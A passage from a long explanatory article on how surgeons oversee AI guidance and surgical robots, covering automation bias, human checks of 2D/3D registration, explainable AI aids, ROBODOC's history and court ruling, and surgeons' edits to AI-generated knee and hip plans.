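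The mock AI's errors may have been easier or harder to spot than those of real software. The acceptance rate depends heavily on this, so it is unclear which way the mock AI may have biased the result. Almost a third of the overlays were wrong, which probably made participants more careful. A surgeon who has seen hundreds of good lines in a row may look less closely at the next one. In this respect, the experiment probably understates the danger of software that is usually right and overstates how often surgeons would reject its good advice.

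No patient was at risk, so the surgeons had less reason to be careful than they would in theatre. Research on other tasks suggests this matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did realistic versions of their own work. Many of the studies that did find it had used online workers with no stake in the result. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effect of incentives in experiments with 3,132 participants, using difficult questions and wrong AI advice. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made people follow the advice less, but they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI.

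These biases do not simply cancel out, so we can't tell from this experiment what share of wrong lines surgeons would follow in theatre. There is stronger evidence that surgeons looking directly at a bad line can approve it more often than not. STITCHES concludes that developers should test guidance tools for automation bias before clinical use, which seems right, since a test like this one is cheap and harms nobody.

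Testing surgeons' responses to wrong overlays is harder during real operations, because researchers could not ethically plant errors and would have to wait for the software to make them. A copy of a trial registration on the website Syfrah describes live AI guidance for keyhole gallbladder removal that marks safe dissection zones in green and unsafe ones in red. Surgeons can have the display switched off at any time. Such a trial could show how surgeons use overlays on moving tissue.

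### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to reduce automation bias is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. For a cutting line, the surgeon would mark a line on the screen before the software showed its own, then look again if the two were far apart. This would suit a single planned incision better than continuous dissection, where stopping every few seconds to draw a line would be impractical.

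Sánchez proposes that clinicians form a diagnosis before consulting AI, but says the effect on diagnosis still needs testing. Tests of similar procedures give the proposal qualified support. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so in the formula r went up and a went down. That tradeoff is worthwhile when a wrong cut is far worse than a needless rejection, but answering first doesn't make people better at telling good advice from bad.

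In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several designs that make people think before accepting AI advice. One asked people for their own decision first. The designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. A manufacturer that designs for user acceptance may therefore remove the step that helps surgeons catch errors.

Comparing an AI recommendation with a better answer may help surgeons more than comparing it with their own first guess. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment in which surgeons rated how well five language models handled 15 complex heart-surgery cases. After seeing experts' answers, the surgeons changed 7.57 per cent of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59 per cent in the opposite direction, so they had more often been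 too generous than too harsh. During an operation, though, surgeons rarely have an expert answer available.

Recording the surgeon's first judgement is useful even if doing so does not change the surgeon's mind. The review of thyroid diagnosis recommends keeping the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. With all three, a hospital can count how often the software turned a right decision into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. The hospital cannot tell from a wrong final decision alone whether the overlay misled the surgeon or the surgeon was already wrong.

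Training is a popular alternative, but little evidence supports it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received AI suggestions with serious errors in half its cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered suggestions. The course did not fully protect physicians from these errors, but since all of them had taken it, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

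In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system produces it and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test any of these measures.

Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from bad advice overall but increased false negatives, or problems the clinicians missed. If a surgical overlay disappears when its prediction is uncertain, the display would need to make the reason obvious, or the surgeon might think there is nothing to avoid.

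## Checking the robot's map of the patient before drilling

A surgeon can compare a projected cutting line with the tissue beneath it, but an error in registration, the alignment of a scan with the patient's body, is harder to see. The error shifts every position the robot works from, yet the plan on the screen still looks right because the software draws the plan and the anatomy from the same scan.

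### From a flat X-ray to a position in the body

Before many spine and pelvis operations, the patient has a CT scan, and the surgeon plans the path of a screw on this 3D image. On the operating table the patient lies differently, so the software has to find where the scanned bone is now. Often it has only flat X-rays to go on. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (2026) notes that such images are fast and cheap, but that clinicians must otherwise relate each one to the 3D plan in their heads. 2D/3D registration does this by computer, typically as follows:

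1. The software starts with a guess at the bone's pose, which consists of six numbers, three for position and three for rotation.
2. From the CT scan, it computes the X-ray that the bone would produce in that pose.
3. It scores how closely this simulated X-ray resembles the real one.
4. It adjusts the six numbers and repeats the comparison until the score stops improving.
5. It uses the final pose to convert positions in the scan into positions in the operating theatre.

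*Misjudging the Machine* (Cho, Taylor and Unberath, 2024) describes this as a search for the pose θ that gives the best similarity S between the X-ray I and P(V, θ), an image simulated from the scan V. A term R steers the search away from unlikely poses. Some newer methods use machine learning for part of this process.

The search can settle on a wrong answer that looks good. Neighbouring vertebrae resemble each other, so a poor first guess may lead the software to the wrong one. Surgeons make this mistake too. According to *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration*, nearly half of spinal neurosurgeons report having operated on the wrong vertebra at least once.

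Depth errors are also hard to see in a single X-ray. Suppose the X-ray source is 1,000 mm from the detector, and a vertebra 40 mm wide lies 700 mm from the source. Moving the vertebra 5 mm sideways shifts its image by about 7 mm, which is easy to see. Moving it 5 mm towards the detector only narrows the image from 57.1 to 56.7 mm, so a pose that is 5 mm too deep can match the X-ray almost perfectly. *Robust Orthogonal-View 2-D/3-D Rigid Registration for Minimally Invasive Surgery* explains that a second X-ray from another angle largely solves this but takes longer to compute.

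A precise robot does not correct any of these errors. If the registration is 4 mm off, a robot accurate to half a millimetre will drill within half a millimetre of a point 4 mm from the target. Rotation errors can be harder to detect because checking a single point can miss them. An alignment rotated by three degrees around one landmark is perfect at that landmark but about 3 mm off 60 mm away. In their mini-review, Cho and colleagues say that surgeons notice and compensate for slight misalignments through experience, whereas current robots typically carry out the plan without independently checking the registration.

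### Why a person has to approve it

The software cannot measure its own error directly, because nobody knows the bone's true pose during the operation. Its similarity score is a poor check, because the software was already optimising that score when it estimated the pose. The mini-review describes an automated verification method that failed in more than 6 per cent of cases, even in the narrow application it was designed for.

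Researchers have therefore turned to human approval. A person looks at the real X-ray with the outline of the simulated one on top, then accepts or rejects the alignment before the robot drills. Rejecting it means taking another X-ray or running the registration again. The person may be a technician or another specialist instead of the surgeon. There is no agreed standard for how good the alignment must be. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from the surgical society SAGES, points out that regulators lack standard measures of registration performance.

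People are mediocre at this task. In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023) asked 22 participants to judge alignments on 12 X-rays of the pelvis. They compared a plain outline with two displays that added either circles around possible mismatches or arrows towards better-matching features. With the same cutoff for an acceptable error in every display, the arrows gave the highest accuracy, at 65.1 per cent. With a separate cutoff for each display, the circles did, at 70.4 per cent. Participants did better than guessing with all three displays, but even the best results left them wrong about a third of the time, which makes an operator's check a weak safeguard.

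In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho and colleagues tracked where participants looked. Those who looked more often and for longer at areas where the two images disagreed judged the size of the error more accurately. A system could perhaps use this to warn users who are about to approve an alignment without having looked at those areas. The evidence is thin, because eye tracking failed for 12 of the 22 participants, who had to be excluded, and a correlation cannot show that directing people's eyes would improve their judgement.

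In *Feeling the Stakes*, Cho, Wu and colleagues tested whether people would do better if more seemed to be at stake. Nine volunteers worked in a mock operating theatre, where a robot arm moved as if inserting a needle whenever they accepted an alignment, and nine worked in an ordinary office. The theatre group clicked about twice as much and rated the impact of their decisions higher. Their accuracy was 73 per cent, against 70 per cent in the office. With such small groups the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement, but it gives no sign that carelessness at a desk explains the poor results.

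### Five engineers and an AI checker

A second program might help if people struggle to judge alignments and software cannot measure its own error. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to compare the real and simulated X-rays and label each alignment "accept" or "reject". Using real and simulated X-rays of five cadaver pelvises, they ran a registration program from many starting poses, which produced both good and bad alignments. They trained the AI on four pelvises at a time and tested it on the fifth.

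To decide the right answer for each alignment, the researchers measured how far, on average, it placed a set of anatomical landmarks from their true positions. An alignment was good if this average was below 2 mm. They acknowledge that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since the accuracy that spine procedures require ranges from 0 to 3.8 mm. An average can also hide a local error. If three landmarks are off by 0.5, 0.5 and 4 mm, the average is 1.7 mm and the alignment passes, even if the screw is going in next to the third landmark.

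The "true" positions were themselves estimates. In *ConRef*, Yue, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the reference alignments in DeepFluoro, apparently the source of these pelvises. They found small discrepancies for most of the scans but flagged 22 of 366 X-rays as possible outliers. The reference positions therefore seem mostly sound, although alignments close to the 2 mm cutoff could be misclassified.

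Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged 12 alignments in each of three conditions: alone, with the AI's answer, and with the AI's answer plus explanations. The cases contained equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers, so that the researchers could see how people handled both. They then weighted the results to match how often each kind of answer occurred in the full test set:

| | Good alignment | Bad alignment |
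|---|---|---|
| AI accepts | 22.6% | 18.8% |
| AI rejects | 5.1% | 53.4% |

On this mix, the accuracies were:

| Who or what decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 54.7% |
| Engineers with the AI and explanations | 68.1% |
| Engineers with the AI | 71% |
| A rule that rejects every alignment | 72.2% |
| AI alone | 76% |

The AI helped the engineers considerably, but they would have scored higher by copying it every time. By the accuracy formula from the gallbladder experiment, they again lost more right answers than they gained by using their own judgement. Radiologists have shown the same pattern. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists scored 0.698 alone and 0.743 with an AI model, on a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of case, while the model alone scored 0.824. The best score, 0.841, came from giving the radiologists'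 input to the model instead.

The rule in the fourth row rejects every alignment. It scores 72.2 per cent because 72.2 per cent of the alignments in the test were bad. It would be useless in practice, because the robot would never drill and the team would keep taking X-rays until it gave up and operated by hand. The test also had an unusually high share of bad alignments, because its starting poses were deliberately varied. If 90 per cent of alignments in an operating theatre were good, rejecting everything would score 10 per cent and accepting everything would score 90 per cent. The AI would score about 81 per cent if it recognised good and bad alignments as often as it did in the test. That is lower than the score for accepting everything, which would let every error through, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety with either mix of alignments.

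The AI's error rates are more informative. On the test mix, it accepted 26 per cent of the bad alignments and rejected 18 per cent of the good ones. Its rejections were also much more reliable than its acceptances. It was right 91 per cent of the time when it rejected an alignment but only 55 per cent of the time when it accepted one, and acceptance leads to drilling. Performance also varied between patients. Across the five pelvises, the AI recognised an average of 74 per cent of the good alignments, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

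For the engineers, Cho and colleagues report only the weighted accuracies and the finding that participants often failed to overrule the AI when it was wrong. Explanations helped modestly with some kinds of error. The difference between 71 and 68.1 per cent means very little, because five people judging 12 cases make only 60 decisions per condition, or 15 for each of the four kinds of AI answer. Correct rejections carry more than half the weight, so one more among those 15 would raise the accuracy by 3.6 points, which is more than the gap. No surgeons took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who know the anatomy would catch more errors.

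### Heat maps and sets of answers

The explanations consisted of two aids. One was a heat map made with Grad-CAM, a common method for showing which parts of an image influenced a model's output. An image-recognition model turns a picture into many small grids, each of which records where a certain learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each grid, averages that over the grid to get a weight, and adds the weighted grids together:

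heat at a point = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the values of the grids at that point and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. Setting negative totals to zero leaves only the areas that supported the answer.

Such a map shows the operator where to look but gives little help in deciding what to conclude. If it highlights the rim of the hip socket when the AI accepts an alignment, the outlines may match well there, or the AI may have mistaken a poor match for a good one. The operator still has to inspect the rim and decide. The map can also highlight a sensible area when the AI's answer is wrong.

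The other aid was conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers. The researchers run the model on calibration cases with known answers and score how badly each prediction fits the truth. They then choose a threshold that 90 per cent of these scores do not exceed. For a new case, the software keeps every answer whose score is within the threshold.

Suppose the score is one minus the probability that the model gives to an answer, and the threshold is 0.7.

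- For one alignment, the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.92 and "reject" 0.08. The scores are 0.08 and 0.92, so only "accept" remains. The operator sees one label, which means that the model is fairly sure.
- For another, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so both labels remain. The model cannot settle the matter, and the operator should look harder or take another X-ray.

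The 90 per cent figure means that about 90 per cent of the sets contain the right answer, provided that new cases resemble the calibration cases. One-label answers can be right less often than that. If 40 of 100 alignments get both labels, those 40 sets must contain the right answer, so all ten expected misses fall among the other 60. One-label answers would then be right only 83 per cent of the time. An operator who relaxes whenever a single label appears would be relying too much on one-label answers.

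### Trust as a goal

The engineers rated the AI as more trustworthy and helpful when it came with explanations, although the explanations did not make them more accurate. The increase in trust is doubtful, because *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), a revised version of the paper, reports that explanations improved people's understanding of the AI's predictions but made no significant difference to trust or workload. The AI alone had the highest accuracy in both versions.

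Even if explanations had clearly raised trust, that alone would not have been a success, because people who trust an AI more may also accept more of its errors. This AI deserved trust when it rejected an alignment but much less when it accepted one, and a single rating of trust in the AI cannot capture that difference. A more useful test would measure whether explanations help people rely on the AI more appropriately.

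*A surgical approach to building impactful artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, compares two studies of AI that analyses surgical video. AI assistance improved accuracy in both, but outcomes varied with the users' expertise and the AI's explainability. The commentary calls for structured evaluation of these human factors. This is a good reason to measure trust, because it affects what a tool does in practice, but not to make a high trust score the aim.

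### When people did reject the errors

Experienced surgeons can overrule an AI that shows them heat maps, at least when they know the images well. Williams, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Surgical Scene Recognition*, asked neurosurgeons, anaesthetists and nurses whether an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, was visible in 15 still frames from brain operations. One group answered unaided, while another saw the AI's prediction and a Grad-CAM heat map for each frame and knew that the AI had been about 81 per cent accurate in earlier tests. Senior neurosurgeons were 77 per cent accurate without the AI and 92 per cent accurate with it, compared with 87 per cent for the AI alone on these frames.

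The published counts also show that the senior surgeons usually rejected wrong advice. The AI missed the aneurysm in two of the seven frames that contained one. Twelve senior surgeons saw these frames with AI help, so they had 24 chances to follow an error. They gave only five wrong answers across all seven frames, so they must have overruled the AI at least 19 of those 24 times, or 79 per cent. In the gallbladder experiment, surgeons rejected 39 per cent of the wrong lines.

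The heat maps may not have caused the improvement. Williams and colleagues had no group that saw predictions without maps, and the aided and unaided answers came from separate surveys nine months apart. Two frames are also a very small sample, and the aneurysms in them may have been obvious to an expert.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) gives better evidence that the right explanation at the right time can help. In its experiment, doctors diagnosed written cases with a simulated AI. They gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and rated their trust after learning the correct diagnosis. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

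The researchers then showed doctors with low trust in the AI reasons in favour of its answer, and those with high trust reasons why it might be wrong. Across this task and a similar one in which laypeople answered science questions, the approach reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but they did not stop people from rejecting good advice. If an operator has approved ten alignments in a row, an alignment checker could similarly show where the next one fits worst. But it would need some way to gauge trust. Srinivasan and Thomason asked for a rating after every case, and could not reliably infer trust from behaviour alone. Unlike these doctors, surgeons also rarely learn the right answer straight after each decision.

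Confidence displays have reached live surgery. Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used software that outlines anatomy on the video during operations on the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain, in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*. The surgeon switches the outline on with a foot pedal and can add a confidence score, such as "Sella: 92%" for the bony hollow that holds the gland. The system ran in six of eight operations and caused no complications, but the trial tested feasibility and did not test whether the score helps surgeons reject a bad outline.

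The software calculates the score by averaging the model's probabilities over the area that the model has labelled as a given structure, so the score gives a surgeon no direct warning about any part of the structure that the model has missed. In tests before the trial, the model found only 13.6 per cent of the area of the carotid arteries, the large vessels on either side of the gland, although the team set out to improve this with more training data.

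## Robots that carry out a plan the surgeon has approved

Once the team has accepted the alignment, some robots cut by themselves, following a plan the surgeon approved earlier. The first on the market was ROBODOC, which hollowed out the thigh bone for hip implants. Caetano da Rosa (2007), in *Robodoc*, traces its history in Germany, where surgeons used it on about 10,000 patients between 1994 and 2004. ROBODOC was a converted industrial robot with no machine learning, but its use provides the longest record of operations in which the surgeon exercises nearly all control before the cutting starts.

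### What the surgeon could change on ROBODOC

Before the operation, the surgeon fixed metal pins in the thigh bone as landmarks, and a CT scan recorded the bone and pins together. The surgeon used a planning computer to choose an implant and set its position. In theatre, the surgeon opened the hip and removed the head of the thigh bone by hand. The robot used the pins to line up the plan with the bone, then milled a cavity for the implant in about 20 minutes. The surgeon could watch on a monitor and interrupt the milling, but could not change the plan during the operation.

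Surgeons sometimes had to take over from the robot. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or manual hip replacement. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18 per cent), the system failed and the surgeons switched to the manual method. They could presumably do this because they still regularly performed the operation by hand.

In the other 61 robotic operations, the implants were straighter than in the manual group, and the patients' legs were closer to equal length. But 11 of these 61 patients later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. Eight needed another operation for repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp, compared with none in the manual group. Leaving out the 13 failed cases makes the comparison less fair, but even if none of those patients had a dislocation, the robotic rate would be 15 per cent, compared with 4 per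 cent in the manual group.

In every repeat operation, surgeons found a torn tendon in the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the pelvis during walking. Honl and colleagues think muscle damage caused the dislocations. The robot had followed its plan accurately, but the plan covered only the bone and not the surrounding muscle, so a surgeon could have reviewed it carefully without finding the problem. The robot also could not feel resistance, and it needed a larger opening than a surgeon working by hand.

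Robotic surgery did better in other trials. Dungy and Netravali (2016), in *Active Robotics for Total Hip Arthroplasty*, describe one in which five of 78 patients in the manual group had a fracture during surgery and none of the 78 in the robotic group did. In another, robotic patients had better hip scores after two and three years, but the difference had faded by five years. Dungy was a paid consultant to Think Surgical, which took over the ROBODOC technology, and Netravali was an employee.

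### The German complaints and the 2006 judgment

German media at first celebrated ROBODOC, and 60 hospitals bought one. In January 2003 the magazine *Der Spiegel* published a critical article in which patients described themselves as crippled, and within a year no German hospital was using the robot. One patient, Erna-Maria Götz, had lost 80 per cent of her ability to walk. She founded a group for people in her position and described the operation as an experience of powerlessness. By 2007 about 200 legal cases were pending.

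The German health insurers' medical service examined 44 malpractice complaints. Its 2005 report, *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts* for short, found the full range of complications known from hip replacement and none specific to the robot. The service's literature review, however, found no proven benefit and some signs of higher complication rates. These findings are compatible, because a dislocated hip looks the same whether a robot or a surgeon prepared the bone. Detecting a raised risk therefore requires comparing complication rates, not just examining individual cases.

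One claim reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, *VI ZR 323/04*, 2006). It concerned a woman who received a hip implant with ROBODOC in September 1995. The operation took five and a half hours and placed the implant exactly, but it damaged a nerve, and she has had trouble moving her leg and foot ever since.

The court accepted that using ROBODOC was not in itself a medical error. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly weighed its expected benefits and its known and suspected drawbacks against standard treatment. If the new method's risks are still unclear, they must also tell the patient unmistakably that it may carry unknown risks, so that the patient can weigh the promised improvement and these risks against the known dangers of the standard method. Doctors need not give a similar warning for a standard method, because telling patients that unknown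 complications can always occur would only confuse and worry them.

The woman had not received this warning, but she still lost her case. Her doctors had told her about possible nerve damage, although they were describing the conventional operation, and she had agreed to surgery knowing of that risk. The court reasoned that she could not claim for a harm whose risk she had accepted just because the doctors had failed to mention other harms that never occurred.

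This limits how much the duty to warn helps patients after an injury. If robots mostly make familiar injuries more frequent, as the 44 complaints and the trial by Honl and colleagues suggest, a hospital that lists those injuries may escape liability even when its warning about the new method was inadequate. The duty may still apply well beyond ROBODOC. In a later ruling on an artificial spinal disc, discussed in *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022), the same court held that a treatment can count as new even if the product has the CE mark required for sale in Europe.

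### Robots that restrain the surgeon's hand

ROBODOC's successor, the TSolution One, still mills the thigh bone by itself. The surgeon can set every aspect of the implant's position in the plan, and registers the bone by touching points on its surface with a probe. Milling takes 5 to 15 minutes. If the bone moves, a sensor on it immediately pauses the cutter, and the surgeon touches a set of markers to realign the robot before milling resumes.

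An automatic pause of this kind reacts faster than a surgeon could, but only to the fault it measures. Dungy and Netravali describe a series of 97 ROBODOC operations, nine of which had technical complications. Five of the complications were pauses that worked as intended. The other four were two cracks in the thigh bone, damage to the rim of the hip socket, and damage to the bony prominence at the top of the thigh.

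Many knee robots divide the work differently from ROBODOC, which the surgeon could only restrain. The German surgeon Henning Windhagen started with ROBODOC in 1999 and now uses a saw on a robotic arm that he guides himself. Buske reports in *Enhanced precision with semi-automatic milling systems* that a CT scan defines the space in which the saw may move, and that the machine prevents the surgeon from moving it outside that space.

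Buske describes this as putting the surgeon back in control, which is partly true. The surgeon decides when to cut and how hard to push, and can feel the bone. But the plan sets the boundary, so with either type of robot, a bad plan leads to a precise cut in the wrong place.

More importantly, a hand-guided saw advances only when someone moves it, while a self-cutting robot continues until it finishes, detects a fault or receives a command to stop. A moment's distraction therefore only delays the operation when the surgeon is guiding the saw, but may damage tissue when the robot is cutting by itself. Some machines combine self-cutting with hand guidance. When the TSolution One prepares a hip socket, for example, its arm holds the reamer at the planned angle and the surgeon does the reaming.

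### One knee replacement, from scan to check

For a patient whose knee has worn down on the inner side, planning software builds a 3D model of the leg from a scan. The AIKNEE system, for example, finds the axes of the thigh and shin bones and measures the angles between them. It then estimates how much bone to remove, predicts the implant size and simulates the fit, according to *Assessment of preoperative planning and intraoperative accuracy of the AIKNEE system*.

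The surgeon reviews this proposal. Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, list 14 values that a surgeon can change: a size, three angles and three positions for each of the two main implant parts. The surgeon can adjust the angles in steps of half a degree and the positions in steps of half a millimetre.

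A scan of a motionless leg cannot show how tight the ligaments are, so during surgery, after registration, the robot measures the gaps between the bones with the knee straight and bent. Wan, Su and colleagues (2021) used these measurements to make decisions during the operation in *Robotic arm-assisted total knee arthroplasty improves preoperative planning and intraoperative decision-making*.

Suppose the gap in the straight knee would be 17 mm on the inner side and 19 mm on the outer side, and the implant's two contact points are 48 mm apart. Tilting the cut through the shin bone by 2.5 degrees removes about 2 mm more bone on the inner side (48 × tan 2.5° = 2.1) and evens out the gap. The tilt also makes the leg 2.5 degrees more bow-legged and changes the gap in the bent knee. The surgeon could instead keep the leg straight and loosen the tight ligament.

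Neither choice is plainly wrong, because surgeons disagree about how to align a knee and the evidence has not shown which way is best. In *VELYS robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, a 2025 comparison with manual surgery, surgeons using the same robot differed in their target alignment, the order of their cuts and how they used the gap measurements. The planned angle of the leg ranged from −4 to 6.5 degrees. An edit to the plan may therefore correct the software or just reflect the surgeon's preference.

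After the last adjustment, the surgeon guides the saw through the cuts and can check them against the plan. *Real-World Outcomes of Robotic Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a 2025 report on five years of operations, found that most measurements closely matched the plan. A close match shows only that the robot carried out the plan. To test whether the plan was good, the surgeon inserts a trial implant, then bends and straightens the knee.

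In one operation, this last test led the surgeons to change the plan. *Intraoperative robot-guided femoral osteotomy during robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty for knee osteoarthritis*, a case report from August 2026, describes a patient with a bone deformity outside the joint. The trial implant stopped the knee from straightening, and neither moving the implant nor removing more bone inside the joint was an acceptable solution. The surgeons designed an additional cut through the thigh bone on the robot's planning system and used the robot to guide it during the same operation, an option ROBODOC's surgeons did not have.

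### How often surgeons change the plan

Surgeons change most of the standard plans that manufacturers send them. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a study of 45 knee replacements in which 91 per cent of the plans needed changes, and another in which correcting a plan took eight minutes on average.

Their own study tested whether AI could predict those changes. They collected 5,409 plans for knee replacements by 39 surgeons, with both the manufacturer's default and the surgeon's corrected version of each plan. For each surgeon, they trained separate models on 70 per cent of the cases and tested them on the rest.

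| | Default plan | AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average corrections needed to match the surgeon's plan | 7.13 | 3.76 |
| Same thigh implant size as the surgeon's plan | 68.4% | 82.2% |
| Same shin implant size as the surgeon's plan | 73.1% | 85.0% |

A "correction" here is one step of half a millimetre, half a degree or one implant size, so moving an implant by 2 mm counts as four. Seven corrections could come from two or three decisions. Lambrechts and colleagues report an improvement of 39.7 per cent, although the averages in the table give 47 per cent. The lower figure is probably the average of each surgeon's own percentage.

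No surgeon in the study edited an AI plan. The 3.76 is the distance between the AI's plan and the one the surgeon made by correcting the default. If surgeons had started from the AI's plan, they might have made fewer changes, either because they were satisfied with it or because it influenced them, as the wrong cutting lines influenced surgeons in the gallbladder experiment.

The AI also learned to imitate each surgeon, including any bad habits. If a surgeon always chose implants one size too large, a perfect model would do the same and need no corrections. Surgeons are also inconsistent. In a study that Lambrechts and colleagues cite, five surgeons planned the same 40 cases more than once, and the agreement between each surgeon's own plans was moderate on two of the planning values and poor on three. Lambrechts worked for Materialise, a company that sells surgical planning software, and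 the plans in the Lambrechts study were for cutting guides made to fit each patient, not for robots. Planning for a robot involves the same choices, but surgeons may edit plans differently when a robot will do the cutting.

Edits seem to make plans more realistic. In another study that Lambrechts and colleagues cite, corrected plans predicted the implant size used in surgery in more than 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 80 per cent for the default plans. But the surgeon who edits the plan usually also picks the implant, so they may be predicting their own preference. The trial fit makes this less circular, because an implant that is clearly too big will not sit properly whatever the surgeon planned.

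No one knows whether surgeons' edits leave patients with less pain or better movement. Finding out would require a trial that randomly assigned patients to edited or unedited plans, with a safeguard for obvious errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, a 2026 review, links AI planning to 40 per cent fewer changes during surgery and slightly better function afterwards. It also reports that AI predicts knee implant sizes with about 93 per cent accuracy, against 45 per cent for manual planning. Surgeons who corrected a 3D plan did about as well as that AI, so its advantage depends heavily on the kind of manual planning it replaces.

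### A proposed outline for the prostate

HYDROS, a robot from the American company PROCEPT BioRobotics, also carries out a plan the surgeon has approved, in this case on soft tissue. It treats an enlarged prostate by cutting away the obstructing tissue with a jet of salt water. The FDA cleared it in August 2024, too late to be included in the count of robots by Lee and colleagues, which included its predecessor, the AquaBeam. On the AquaBeam, the surgeon drew the treatment outline on an ultrasound image. The HYDROS software proposes the outline, and the surgeon confirms or changes it before the waterjet starts.

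The surgeon reviews this plan on images of the prostate in its current position, so no earlier scan has to be aligned. But the patient is already under anaesthetic, so the surgeon has less time to reflect than with a plan received days ahead. An outline that is too small leaves some of the obstruction behind, while one that extends too far can damage the muscle that holds back urine or the tissue needed for ejaculation.

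The main evidence on results comes from the AquaBeam. In the WATER trial, which the manufacturer funded, 181 men had either waterjet treatment or the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes the tissue with an electrically heated loop. Urinary symptoms improved about equally over six months, and fewer men in the waterjet group lost the ability to ejaculate. Surgeons drew the treatment outlines themselves, so the trial supports the waterjet but provides little evidence about the software's proposals. To judge the software, researchers would need to compare its outlines with the ones surgeons approve, and then with the patients' results. No such comparison appears to have been published.

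### When nobody edits the plan

*AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty* (2026) describes patients whose plans came from AIJOINT, a Chinese program. The operating surgeon reviewed each plan and could refine it by hand, but accepted every one unchanged.

This could mean that the plans were excellent, that the surgeon approved them in a hurry, or some of each. It could also mean that the surgeon preferred to leave adjustments until the operation, which the study allowed when the bone or soft tissue required them. The rate of edits cannot separate these explanations, as two invented hospitals illustrate:

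| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans per 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Share of flawed plans the surgeon corrects | 50% | 10% |
| Share of good plans the surgeon edits anyway | 1% | 1% |
| Plans edited per 100 | about 2 | about 2 |
| Flawed plans that reach the operating theatre per 100 | 1 | 9 |

Both hospitals could report that surgeons accepted 98 per cent of plans unchanged, but patients at Hospital B face nine times as many flawed plans.

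Changes made during surgery help to tell them apart. *B-onic Platform* (2026) reports how often surgeons in several specialties at one hospital departed from a digital plan they had already checked in a 3D display. They did so in 11 of 308 operations (3.6 per cent), down from 12.2 per cent before the hospital introduced the system. This suggests that the plans or the checking had improved, although other things may have changed over the same period. The operations did not involve robots, and a low figure is less reassuring when a robot does the cutting, because the surgeon has fewer chances to notice a problem.

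Hospitals could also record how long surgeons spend on each plan, or ask a second surgeon to plan a sample of cases without seeing the software's version. The most direct test would be to slip a few deliberately flawed plans from old cases into the surgeon's queue. This would put no patient at risk, unlike planting errors in a live operation. The results would also show whether surgeons are losing the ability to plan for themselves, a risk that Vaishya and Vaish (2026) raise in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*.

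### When the robot works out its own movements

The FDA has allowed robots that do the cutting themselves in knee replacement since 2019, when it cleared the TSolution One. The robot's cutter follows a path set before the operation, so the surgeon can review the plan and the manufacturer can test in advance how accurately the machine follows it.

ArthroCut, the experimental system that learned from recordings of 21 knee operations, removes part of that safeguard. The surgeon can still approve the flat surfaces the saw should leave, but the model decides how to cut them, one command at a time, using live data from its cameras and trackers. It produces a command about every 0.3 seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each one. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the live data improved the underlying model's success rate more than the scans and plan did. The model succeeded 12 per cent of the time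 with the scans and plan added, 68 per cent with the live data added and 86 per cent with both.

That 86 per cent is an average over six cuts. Four of the cuts succeeded in all seven trials, but the cut across the shin bone and one of the bevelled cuts on the thigh bone succeeded in only four each. Between one and four of the seven artificial knees therefore had all six cuts right. Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to the two bevelled cuts, but in their results one of those succeeded in every trial. Their photographs also suggest a problem with the shin bone cut, since they show a small gap beneath that part of the implant.

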